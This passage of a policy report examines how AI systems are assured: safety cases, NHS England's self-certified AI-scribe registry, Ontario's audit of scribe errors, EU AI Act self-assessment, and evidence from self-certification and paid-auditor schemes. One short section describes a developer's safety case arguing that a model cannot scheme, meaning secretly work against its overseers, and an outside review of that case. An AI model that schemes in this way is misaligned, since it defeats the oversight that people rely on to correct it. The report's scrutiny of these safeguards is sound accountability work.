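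Her point about bias has had a better reception, even from people who work on safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and deserves attention. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without it.

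Haddon-Cave wanted to change the task by renaming the documents "risk cases", so that writers would examine why a hazard might make an aircraft unsafe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York similarly advised writers to argue that "the risks are controlled", and to point out where more work was needed. The MOD rejected the name "risk case" as confusing. Renaming the documents probably wouldn't have changed much, but it might help to give writers a different instruction. For each serious hazard, a hospital could have someone write the best argument that it will still hurt a patient, then see whether the supplier can answer it.

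Another remedy is to record doubts. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, writers and reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or piece of evidence might not hold. For the X-ray software, the defeater "the test included no portable machines" would stay in the safety case until someone tested the software with portable machines or the hospital accepted the gap.

The Nimrod case shows the limits of recording doubts. BAE Systems' reports listed the open hazards, but the people who signed hadn't read the reports properly. Recorded doubts would be more useful with a rule that nobody may approve the system while a potentially fatal hazard is still open.

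The customer can also appoint an independent safety assessor. The Military Aviation Authority considers it essential for someone to challenge the claims and assumptions, and says organisations often overlook the skills this takes. But appointing someone independent does not guarantee effective scrutiny. The MOD had paid for an independent adviser on the Nimrod, and a witness at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. An assessor of the X-ray software would need to read the supplier's full test report and spend some time in the radiology department, preferably at a weekend.

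### When AI developers write their own safety cases

The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases too. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that a model was unable to "scheme", or secretly work against the people who oversee it. The argument depends on the model lacking this ability, so the company's tests have to be hard enough to reveal the ability if it exists.

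Outside reviewers then examined that safety case using Assurance 2.0. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), argues that safety cases need outside scrutiny to hold developers to account. Such scrutiny is not yet routine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites research on safety cases for AI alignment by companies, independent researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute, and notes that none of it had been formally peer reviewed. It suggests that the field moves too quickly for that.

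Developers may also control whether anyone outside the company reviews their evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework under which an internal safety group "may opt to" get independent expert opinion on the evidence. The paper gives the company half marks for outside vetting of its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a stronger arrangement in which developers would still make the safety claims, but independent auditors would verify them using secure access to non-public information.

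A hospital might buy a product that runs on one of these models from a supplier that didn't build the model. The developer's safety case would then be a third document, even further removed from how the ward uses the product. It would also address a different risk, since a model that is unable to scheme can still write down the wrong dose.

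## How reliable is supplier self-certification?

Self-certification, in which a supplier declares that its own product meets requirements, works well when outsiders can easily test the claim, faults show up quickly, and suppliers lose more than they gain by making a false declaration. Few AI systems meet all three conditions. Even so, a GP practice with no time to study a supplier's safety case may check whether the supplier is on an official list, which may consist of companies that certified themselves.

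### England's registry of AI scribes

NHS England opened a national registry of companies that sell AI scribes on 16 January 2026. It started with 19 suppliers, including Accurx and Heidi Health. By late April there were 23, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026), and by 8 October there were 30.

In NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice that invites companies to apply, each applicant must submit:

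- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, the NHS's standard questionnaire on matters such as clinical safety, data protection and security, with the certificates to go with it;
- proof that it has registered the product as a Class I (lowest-risk) medical device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and that it monitors safety after sale;
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as case studies;
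- a document on the AI model's accuracy, limits and bias;
- a video of up to three minutes for each feature;
- prices, and details of how the product connects to patient records;
- a declaration about the product's capability and performance, signed by an authorised officer.

A procurement hub then reviews the application "for completeness" within two weeks, tells the supplier about any errors or missing documents, and gives feedback on the videos. The notice doesn't provide for anyone to run the product on a test consultation. It describes the registry as a place where suppliers can "self-declare compliance" and makes them responsible for keeping their documents up to date.

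NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that NHS England endorses none of the suppliers and does only "preliminary completion checks". Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* adds that the local NHS organisation is responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A practice that picks a listed scribe still has to do its own DPIA and safety case.

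### What a listing tells a customer

A listing shows that a company filed the right papers and that an officer signed for them, but not whether the accuracy figures in those papers are correct or whether anyone outside the company has tried to reproduce them. It still has some value, because a company with no safety documents should fail the completeness check. NHS buyers can also ask the hub for the evidence instead of requesting it from each of the 30 companies. The document on accuracy and bias is probably the most useful to a practice, since Accurx's DPIA template gives no error rate.

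Before the registry, even basic facts were hard to confirm. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review from November 2025, found 118 AI scribes on the market. Only nine claimed to be Class I medical devices, and the reviewers could confirm only six of those on the MHRA's register. The other three may have been registered under different names, but a busy GP would have had no easy way to tell.

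People read more assurance into a listing than NHS England gives. In NHS Confederation's *Healthcare leaders welcome new national registry for AI note taking tools*, the membership body's director of policy welcomed tools that leaders "can be sure comply with clinical safety and data standards". Optum (EMIS), which makes patient record software, announced that its listing showed that its scribe met national standards, and called the listing an "accreditation". In the same announcement, it said the scribe would go into pilot "in the coming weeks". It's not clear how a product that had not yet entered its pilot met the requirement for evidence of benefit in the NHS, though the company may have used evidence about the underlying technology.

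NHS England's publicity encourages readers to assume that it has checked whether registered suppliers meet its standards. *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) calls the registry "self-certified" but also says it "requires suppliers to comply with standards", and doesn't explain that NHS England checks only whether the paperwork is complete. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* also notes that NHS bodies have been told to adopt scribes "at pace". A manager with that instruction and an official list of suppliers will be strongly tempted to rely on the list instead of checking the suppliers.

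### What has happened since the launch

NHS England has published no evaluation of whether listed products match their paperwork. It most often cites a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, which found that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. But that study covered only one scribe and its headline results concern time, so they give little indication of how often the other 29 suppliers' products record the wrong drug.

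HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* names Optum (EMIS) among the original 19, but by October it was the only one of them missing from the list. NHS England's page gives no reason. The company may have withdrawn or changed its product, so its absence isn't evidence of a failed check, but a practice that chose the scribe because it was listed would want to know that it had gone.

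*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from the statutory patient watchdog Healthwatch England, includes several stories of patients who noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes another whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of one kind of nerve damage. The AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. A third patient's note recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

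These cases can't show that listed scribes are unsafe. Healthwatch England collected only 44 stories, from people who chose to send them in, and doesn't name the products. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. But the stories do show that the people who sent them in, rather than the registry, are finding the errors.

### What Ontario's auditor found

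Ontario used suppliers' declarations in a similar way, and an auditor later reviewed the files. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 AI scribe suppliers for healthcare providers to buy from. Suppliers first had to attest that they met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that did moved to a scored second stage, in which each supplier ran the same two simulated consultations through its scribe and submitted the notes for medical professionals to assess.

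The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) compares the declarations with the evidence behind them.

| What suppliers declared or described | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| Their scribes produced comprehensive notes. | All 20 made at least one type of error in the two tests. |
| They held the necessary security and privacy documents. | Eleven submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. |
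| They stored and processed data in Canada. | Supply Ontario didn't ask for evidence. |
| They had processes to limit bias. | Supply Ontario didn't ask for test results. |
| They hadn't edited the notes they sent in. | Nobody watched them produce the notes. |

Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine included made-up information, such as blood tests and referrals that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests. These errors appeared even though suppliers could have run the recordings several times and sent in the best version.

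Supply Ontario knew about these errors and approved the suppliers anyway, because its scoring gave accuracy little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, while a company's presence in Ontario was worth 159. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum for any single criterion. A supplier could have lost all 93 points for accuracy, system security and bias controls and still passed by 66 points with full marks on everything else.

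Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* says doctors had heard that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and secure storage. The article's two writers, family doctors who use scribes, consider the reliance on suppliers' own reports a more important finding than the errors in the notes. The journalist Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, later reported that one approved supplier's website carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist, a problem the approval process had also missed.

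Ontario's experience shows how easily a buyer can learn something that a declaration leaves out. Anyone comparing the two recordings with the notes could see that a drug was wrong. But two recordings are a very small test, and Ontario's experience doesn't give an error rate for English products.

The auditor cited England as a better example because the NHS had told its organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. But a Class I registration is largely a supplier's declaration. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that only devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from an outside body. By the end of July, two months after the audit, many scribes no longer had to register.

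### Deciding which rules apply

Under the MHRA's guidance of 29 July, an AI scribe's legal status depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets out in its instructions, labels and advertising. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check isn't a medical device, but one that also suggests diagnoses is.

The guidance gives an example of two scribes with identical functions. One company sells its scribe as a way to summarise conversations, while the other claims that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Only the second is a medical device, although both could drop the word "null" from a test result.

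There are good reasons to regulate by purpose, since otherwise a word processor in a hospital might need to be registered as a medical device. The MHRA also restricts suppliers' ability to avoid regulation through careful wording. A company can't advertise an "insights" feature that suggests treatments and then escape the rules with a disclaimer that the product isn't for diagnosis.

But a supplier can still avoid the device rules by making more modest claims about its product, without making its notes any more accurate. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that similar products may face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that more responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and trusts. Device status would have brought some useful duties. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains that device manufacturers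 must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

The change also leaves the registry's requirements unclear. The notice to suppliers, last edited in February, asks for Class I registration, while the July guidance to customers asks for MHRA registration only "as applicable". NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, says boards must understand what their chosen product is for and review any new feature that might change its status, but a hospital can review a new feature only if the supplier discloses it.

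### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives suppliers a similar choice. Article 6(3) lets a supplier decide that its system isn't high-risk, even though it belongs to a use on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring or credit scoring. The system must not pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, and it must do one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task;
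- improving work that a person has already finished;
- spotting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Suppose a supplier sells software that puts job applications into a standard layout before a recruiter reads them. It could fairly call this preparation. If the next version also shortens each application to half a page, the software determines which parts of a candidate's career the recruiter sees. The supplier may still call that preparation, and it will be the first to judge whether that description is accurate.

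This judgement matters to customers because the FRIA duty applies only to high-risk systems. A public employment office that accepts the supplier's view may never start an assessment. If the supplier is wrong, the law still treats the system as high-risk, but the office may not find out until an authority investigates.

The supplier must write down its reasons for claiming the exemption before it sells the system, show them to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for exempt systems, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the May 2026 deal on the amended Act restored it. Journalists and rival companies can therefore search the database for doubtful exemptions. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's draft guidelines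 on classification. Clear examples in them would make a weak claim to exemption harder to defend.

A supplier that accepts the high-risk label usually also checks its own compliance. Under Article 43 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the assessment route depends on the type of system.

| Type of high-risk system | Who does the conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and benefit claims | The supplier |
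| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face recognition, where the supplier has fully applied official standards | The supplier or a notified body, as the supplier chooses |
| The same biometric uses, where standards don't exist or the supplier hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, which for riskier devices is a notified body |

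The Act calls a supplier's own assessment "internal control". The supplier confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and checks its technical documents against the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. An authority can ask for the documents later, but nobody outside the supplier has to read them before the first sale.

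A self-assessment means less when there is no agreed standard to assess against, and the Act's rule for biometric systems reflects this. For hiring and credit scoring, however, the Act lets the supplier assess itself whether or not a standard exists. Missing standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists them as still in development. If the standards are late again, a company that sells hiring software will have to decide for itself what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means and whether its software meets it.

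One argument for internal control is that outside assessors could become a bottleneck for thousands of products. Another is that a supplier that must compile a full technical file may find faults while doing so. The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of suppliers' duties. It is uncertain whether this will be enough, because the duties don't yet apply, but several older schemes relied on companies' own assessments in much the same way.

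### Safe Harbor and the companies nobody checked

From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the EU by joining Safe Harbor, a scheme run by the US Department of Commerce. A company declared every year that it followed seven privacy principles, and the department put the company on a public list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against companies that broke their promises.

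In 2008 Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked the whole Safe Harbor list for a study called *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 companies were current members. Just 348 of those met even the most basic requirements, such as giving people a proper route for complaints. Connolly also found that 206 companies claimed on their websites to be members when they weren't.

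Connolly could find most of this by reading privacy policies, but for years hardly anyone with power over the companies checked. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. In 2014 it settled with 12 companies over allegedly false claims of current membership. The settlements barred the companies from making such claims again but imposed no fines. A company that let its membership lapse and kept the logo on its website therefore risked very little.

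The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of US government surveillance, so the judgment doesn't establish whether self-certification is reliable. The schemes that replaced it also let companies certify themselves.

Safe Harbor was a test of the kind of declaration that is easiest to check. A visitor to a company's website can see whether it has a complaints procedure, but not whether the company shares customer records with its advertising partners. If two-thirds of the current members failed on the visible requirements, there's little reason to think they did better on the ones outsiders can't check.

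### Food additives declared safe by their makers

American law exempts a food ingredient from pre-market approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. Under the system the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in the late 1990s, a manufacturer could decide for itself whether an ingredient qualified and choose whether to tell the agency.

In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Thomas Neltner and colleagues looked up who had made each of the 451 determinations that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012.

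| Who judged the additive safe | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% | 101 |
| An employee of a consultancy that the manufacturer chose | 13.3% | 60 |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultancy chose | 64.3% | 290 |

All 451 safety determinations came from people with ties to the manufacturer. The sample probably makes the system look better than it is, because it includes only companies that volunteered to show the FDA their reasoning.

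The study measured conflicts of interest, not harm. Many of the additives may be safe, and a toxicologist on a company's panel can reach the right answer. But anyone else would find it very hard to tell from experience whether an additive is safe. If one slightly raises the risk of heart disease over 20 years, no shopper will trace a heart attack to the food that contained it. Food makers used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, for decades before the FDA ruled in 2015 that experts no longer generally recognised the oils as safe.

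### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is more demanding than either scheme, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft type. But the FAA delegates much of the detailed work to the manufacturer's own employees, who review designs on the agency's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor. During development, the company also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

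When Boeing's engineers assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't, they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so they didn't treat it as potentially catastrophic. The US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic, and that Boeing hadn't told the FAA.

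An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not sent those engineers documents explaining the change.

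Not every delegated judgement is unreliable. Supporters of delegation can point out that the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer, and that the government would struggle to employ enough engineers to repeat a manufacturer's work. In the case of the 737 MAX, the judgement that failed was an assumption about how people would react, and the aircraft had changed after the regulator formed its view of it. AI scribes raise both problems, because their safety cases assume that tired clinicians will notice errors, and suppliers can replace the underlying model overnight.

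Fear of punishment didn't prevent the crashes either. A company can persuade itself that an accident won't happen even when it has a great deal to lose. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the grounding of the fleet cost it far more.

### Where self-declaration works

American car makers have certified their own vehicles since the late 1960s. The government publishes safety standards with detailed test procedures, and the manufacturer declares that each car meets them. New models don't need government approval before sale. For a crash test, the procedure specifies the speed, the barrier, the dummies and the forces allowed on them, so two competent laboratories should get similar results.

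The regulator then buys some new cars and runs the tests itself. Manufacturers don't know exactly which models it will choose, and if a car fails, its manufacturer may have to recall every car of that type. US road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles travelled in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Seat-belt laws, better roads and better medical care explain much of the improvement, and roads also became much safer in European countries that approve cars before sale. The figures show that large safety gains are possible under self-certification, but not that it is the better system.

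The same system coped badly with a fault that took years to appear. Takata's airbag inflators could pass a test when new but become unstable after long exposure to heat and humidity, then explode and spray metal at the car's occupants. Takata had also given car makers false test data. The resulting recall, of about 67 million inflators, was the largest in American history, but it came only after many of them had been on the road for a decade or more.

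A false declaration loses a company money on average only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the gain. Suppose a supplier earns an extra £500,000 by overstating its product's accuracy and has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed £10 million to deter it. If the buyer tested every product and the chance rose to 80%, a penalty just over £625,000 would be enough. Regular testing can therefore greatly reduce the fine needed to deter false declarations. It also catches honest mistakes, which fines alone would not.

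| Scheme | Could an outsider test the claim easily? | Did faults show quickly? | Was a false claim costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Yes for published policies, no for actual use of data | No | Rarely |
| US food additives | No | No | Rarely |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No, because the regulator lacked key information | Only in service, with fatal results | Yes, but only after the crashes |
| US crash standards | Yes, and the regulator does | Usually, though not with Takata | Yes |

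### How AI systems compare

Some claims about an AI scribe fit the crash-test model well. If a supplier says its product saves notes directly into the practice's record system, staff will find out on the first morning whether that's true. If it isn't, they can complain, withhold payment or switch to a rival. A practice can reasonably take the supplier's word for this kind of claim.

Accuracy is different, but it needn't be hard to test. NHS England could give every supplier the same 200 recorded consultations, with a range of accents and background noise, and watch the scribes process them. Two recordings were enough for Ontario to find that 12 products got the drug wrong. But a scribe's performance also depends on the room, the microphone and the patients, so a practice could learn from a national test which products to avoid, but not exactly how many errors to expect.

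Errors in everyday use are easy to miss. If a practice uses a scribe in 1,000 consultations a week, with a serious mistake in one of every 500 notes, and doctors catch three-quarters of the mistakes, about 26 a year will stay in patients' records. Each patient would see at most one odd entry, and nobody would see a pattern. A doctor who doubts a Scribe note a month later can't check it against the audio, because Accurx has already deleted the recording. NHS England advises organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's. A practice could do this by checking a small sample of notes on the day of the consultation.

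Faults in other AI systems may be even harder to see. When hiring software wrongly rejects a job applicant, they get the same email as every other rejected applicant. To show that the software disadvantages older applicants, someone would need the results for hundreds of people, which usually only the employer and the supplier have.

The penalties for a false declaration are also uncertain. NHS England's notice to scribe suppliers does not set out any spot checks or a specific punishment for an untrue statement, although a company that lied could face a claim for misrepresentation or lose its place on the list. Buyers can add their own penalties. In a joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

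That last right matters because a declaration describes the product as it was on the day the officer signed. A car stays the same for months after its crash test, but a scribe may get a new language model in that time and make different mistakes. The supplier could sign a fresh declaration after each update, but unless someone reruns the recordings, the practice will have only the company's word that the new version is as good as the old one.

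## Does paying an outside assessor solve the problem?

An outside assessor can catch what a supplier's own staff miss or prefer not to report, but is much less reliable when the supplier chooses and pays the assessor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. A reform that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors removed most of the false reports. In New York City, companies still choose and pay the auditors of their AI hiring tools.

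### How an outsider comes to lean

Suppose a company sells a city benefit-ranking software and pays a consultancy £30,000 a year to assess it. A harsh report could cost the consultancy £150,000 in fees over five years, and other suppliers may hear that it is difficult to work with. A lenient report would hurt the consultancy only if someone later showed that the report was wrong. The consultancy can be lenient without writing anything false, by giving the supplier the benefit of the doubt on close calls, such as whether a gap between two groups of claimants is big enough to mention.

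Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did, and when the same person had audited the factory before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that payment caused the gap.

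The supplier can also influence the result by writing the brief. If the brief covers only the accuracy of the software's scores, the consultancy can do flawless work without examining what happens to a family while the city withholds the family's payment. The supplier may also control what the consultancy sees, for example by choosing which records to provide or by offering a demonstration instead of access to the live system.

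A supplier that owns the assessor's report can withhold it if it is unfavorable and hire someone else. Suppose seven in ten competent assessors would fail the product. If the supplier commissions three separate reports and publishes only the most favorable, it has about a two in three chance of getting a pass. A customer who sees that report can't know about the other two. Printing "paid for by the supplier" on the cover wouldn't reveal them, and the experiments on disclosing conflicts of interest suggest it wouldn't make readers wary enough.

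### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on paid assessors, from a two-year field experiment run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

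The system had good safeguards on paper. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

In practice, hardly anyone believed the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the readings. The regulator's staff gave the reports little more than a cursory look.

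The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the rest under the existing one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
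| Who checked the readings? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end, they also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where the auditors didn't expect to be checked. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimney.

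For airborne particles, auditors in the ordinary system reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors also reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. An auditor inventing a reading had good reason to put it just under the limit, because the plant would then pass without the reading looking implausibly low.

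Across all pollutants, the reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to around 5%. It also led plants to pollute less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

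The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, and many of them still exceeded it. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

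### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but it can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every plant in the reformed group got all three. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately.

Many audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from the reform attracting more honest firms. Extra income alone can't explain it either, because it would have affected a firm's audits under both systems.

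The evidence about the bonus is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as the bonus began. Auditors probably became more accurate because they were now paid for accuracy, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately, so another change affecting this group at the same time could have caused the jump. The repeat readings may also have helped on their own. Auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after the colleges recently checked one of their plants, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

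The parts of the reform also depend on each other, so a regulator that copied only one shouldn't expect the Gujarat results. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and still make up the numbers. Checks do less if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. An auditor assigned at random can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs.

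The reform was probably worth its cost. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, though they warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors.

The results apply best to the parts of an AI assessment that someone else can measure again. A second assessor could rerun an AI scribe on the same recordings and count the wrong drug names. But repeating a measurement can't show whether an assessor was right to call a residual risk "acceptable", so it would be hard to pay a bonus for getting that right. Gujarat's plants also cleaned up partly because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and an honest report on an AI system may have no such consequence.

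### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) adopted the detailed rules after two drafts and two public hearings, and they took effect in July 2023. In the online comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, one person argued that the rules should also regulate the auditors.

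The supplier can arrange one audit that every employer buying the tool can rely on, which has the same appeal as a supplier's draft DPIA. It also means that the supplier may pick the auditor whose report its customers need before they can legally use the tool.

The rules, which ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces, require an auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". An auditor fails the test if it:

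- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the supplier or with an employer that wants to use the tool;
- has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either of them at any point during the audit.

This excludes the supplier's staff, its investors and anyone who helped build the tool. But a firm can pass even if the supplier picked it and it hopes to get the same job next year. The second and third conditions apply only during the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the supplier a month after signing the report. Canada's guidance for peer reviewers is stricter about payment, since it treats the reviewer's fee as a possible conflict of interest.

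The rules also don't settle the details of access. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the auditor has to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor then has to negotiate with the company that holds the data, which is often also the auditor's client.

### How the impact ratio works

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor divides the percentage of the group that the tool selected by the percentage for the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the percentage of each group that scored above the median. The law doesn't require results for age or disability.

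Suppose a retailer's tool chooses whom to interview. The figures are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Selected | 200 | 126 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 |

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.84 is just above that. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might well be breaking discrimination law.

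Suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 126 of 400 women, and their ratio would be 0.63. If it selected all 100, the ratio would be 1.13. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 0.84 looks much less certain once these applicants are considered.

Combining data from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. The National Law Review explains that the rules let an employer rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if the employer has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Two employers might set different pass marks on the same tool, so that a large one selects 600 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women, while a small one selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women. The small employer's impact ratio for women would be 0.5, but the ratio in the combined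 data would be 0.95, and the small employer could post that figure on its website.

### What employers have published

An early search by Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They call this "null compliance" because nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if its tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other criterion, and the employer itself decides whether the tool does. An employer that sees bad results can reconsider whether the law covers its tool, which may help explain why 96% of the impact ratios in those 13 reports were above 0.8.

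Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for well over a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

The audits were also of poor quality. Of the 116, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave enough detail for a calculation like the one above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The share falls to 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the others. About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants. At least one auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and an audit of random scores can't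 show whether the tool treats anyone unfairly.

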